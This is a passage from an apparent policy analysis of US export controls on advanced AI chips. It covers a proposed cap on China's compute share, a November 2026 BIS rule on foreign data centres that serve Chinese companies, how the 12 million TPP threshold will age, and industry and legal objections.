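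China is probably already far above both caps. In 2025, IFP estimated that the United States had five times China's capacity in AI supercomputers, which would put China at 20 per cent of the US level. ChinaTalk's figures imply a Chinese total of about six million H100-equivalents. The United States would need 60 million for China's total to be 10 per cent of its own, and 120 million for 5 per cent. Epoch AI expects Nvidia, by far the largest supplier, to ship 23 million worldwide in 2026.

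Commerce would therefore have to apply the presumption of denial to practically every licence application, even for chips below the SCALE Act's per-chip ceiling. That would last for years, because even if China's total stopped growing, the American total would have to quadruple to bring China's down from IFP's figure of 20 per cent of the American total to 5 per cent.

Washington can't order Huawei to make fewer chips. Every Ascend that Huawei produces counts toward the cap and reduces what American companies may sell. The cap works against one purpose of the bill, which is to crowd Chinese chips out of their home market.

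The formula is also much more sensitive to errors about China than to errors about the United States. If officials overlook a million H100-equivalents in American data centres, the room under the cap changes by 50,000, but if they overlook a million in China, it changes by a million. Estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million. These errors don't affect the decision while China is so far above the cap, but they would if its total came close to 5 per cent of the American total.

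The hardware that Chinese companies can use remotely is the hardest of the four totals to define. Most large cloud companies rent chips to anyone who opens an account, so this total, read literally, might include most of the world's public clouds. Counting only what Chinese customers rent would be more sensible, but the operators hold that information, and many of them are outside the United States.

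### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force on 19 November 2026 limits the computing power that each foreign data centre supplies to Chinese companies, but not China's total. BIS states in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the aim is to stop companies from embargoed countries using American chips abroad to train advanced models. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre that it knows supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to such companies.

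Suppose a data centre in Johor orders 1,000 more B300s. The seller has to work through these questions:

1. **Who are the customers?** The seller must obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks, which have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control. A Singaporean start-up whose ultimate parent company is in Shenzhen counts as Chinese. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.
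2. **Do other customers work for Chinese companies?** An Indonesian company that trains a model for a Chinese one, or supplies models to it, also counts.
3. **How much computing power do these customers get?** The operator adds up the TPP, including any in linked data centres, which are sites whose networks let them share work and data as one system. Splitting the chips between two connected buildings doesn't help.
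4. **Does the data centre refuse to answer, or can't it?** BIS then presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping.
5. **Is the total above 12 million?** If so, the seller needs a licence, and BIS reviews the application case by case.
6. **Where is the data centre?** Malaysia is one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where advanced chips now need a licence whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of smuggling there higher than normal. Companies with an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the sales every month.

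The rule also applies after the chips arrive. If the operator buys them for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to Alibaba, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the servers have not moved.

Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and warns that applying by then isn't enough. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator whose application is still pending.

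BIS exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users. The exemption could cover a lot of computing power. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chips that rank videos can also train other models, so BIS will have to check that they don't.

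The rule has other, more obvious gaps. It covers only foreign data centres, so a Chinese company can still rent computing power in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this. And because the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, a Chinese company could rent slightly less than 12 million TPP from each of 50 unconnected operators, for a total equivalent to about 38,000 H100s. It couldn't train one large model across them, but it could serve users from all 50, since answering separate requests doesn't require fast links between data centres.

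How much the rule slows China depends mostly on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops delays China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by five or six months. Chinese models may fall behind by less than that, because developers can copy methods and learn from other companies' models.

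### How well 12 million TPP will age

Newer chips reach the limit in much smaller numbers than the H100 does.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 301 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | about 215 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |
| Rubin Ultra (planned) | about 150,000 | about 80 |

National Law Review uses slightly lower speeds for the B200 and B300 and gets 334 and 223 chips. Three 72-chip B300 racks come to 11.7 million TPP by its figures and 12.1 million by those in the table, so whether a buyer needs a licence for the third rack depends on which figures are used.

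The crossing-time formula gives a rough lifetime for the limit. An ordinary data centre that rents one B300 rack, about 4 million TPP, to Chinese customers is 1.6 doublings below the limit. If it always replaces the rack with the newest model, it crosses the limit in 2.3 years at the 1.43-year doubling time for data-centre chips, 3.5 years at Epoch AI's 2.25-year doubling time, and 5.3 years at the slowest published rate. If the operator instead keeps its spending constant, its computing power doubles about every two years and it crosses in a little over three.

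Nvidia has already used up most of that time. One rack of 72 Rubin chips has about 10 million TPP, 84 per cent of the limit. Another 20 per cent increase would put a single rack over the limit.

For consumer products, however, a limit on total computing power stays suitable for far longer than a threshold on single chips. A gaming card would have to be about 1,800 times as powerful as an RTX 5090 to reach 12 million by itself, which would take 15 years at the fastest of these rates and 37 years at the rate gaming cards have improved since 2018. Gaming cards therefore don't need an exemption from a limit like this.

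The limit is also low enough that BIS could raise it if small data centres start to cross it. The Diffusion Rule began to control models at 10^26 training operations. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, so a training run of that size would take more than four years even at full theoretical speed. But smaller runs matter too. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A data centre at the 12 million limit could have done that in about five months.

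BIS has also measured data centres by electricity, telling exporters in May 2025 guidance to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts. A fixed limit on power loosens over time, because 10 megawatts of B300s do about 1.8 times as much computing as 10 megawatts of H200s. A limit in TPP becomes stricter instead. Regulators who can't promise regular updates should choose between them based on whether they would rather the limit become too loose or too strict.

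### Objections from operators and chipmakers

Data-centre operators' first objection is that they would lose customers. One Singapore-based group told the *Financial Times* that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US", according to Tom's Hardware. Before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud partners verbally that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, though Nvidia has not confirmed this. The quota resembles an older test that BIS now says it has applied since 2023, under which chips needed a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

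AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure is only about two weeks old and includes delays as well as cancellations, so some of the business may return once BIS starts issuing licences. Banks have reportedly put related loans on hold.

Operators can point out that Nvidia, which says it is short of supply, can send a refused chip to someone else, while they can't move a building in Johor. Supporters of the rule reply that those buildings filled up with Chinese tenants because American rules kept the same chips out of China.

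Operators also complain that the rule is hard to follow. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether they must add up the computing power that separate Chinese customers use. Ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 200 H100s use 3.2 million TPP apiece, well under the limit, but nearly 32 million in total. An operator that guesses wrong either breaks the law or turns away legal business. BIS could clarify this in one sentence, and it is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

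In 2025, chipmakers were already calling the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, 26.9 million TPP per customer a year, outdated. The new limit is less than half of that, and WilmerHale calls it "notably low". The two limits aren't quite comparable, because the old one applied to every customer's purchases and the new one counts only the computing power a data centre supplies to companies from embargoed countries. A European hospital can buy as many chips as it likes under the new limit. BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. But chipmakers still have to question every foreign data centre to learn which ones need a licence.

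The most serious objection is legal. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 export control law lets BIS regulate a service that a foreign company provides on chips it already owns. BIS bases its authority on treating a change of use as a transfer of the chip, but it had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that authority explicitly. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity* reported in November that the Senate had not yet acted. Until it does, an operator that loses its Chinese customers has a plausible legal case.
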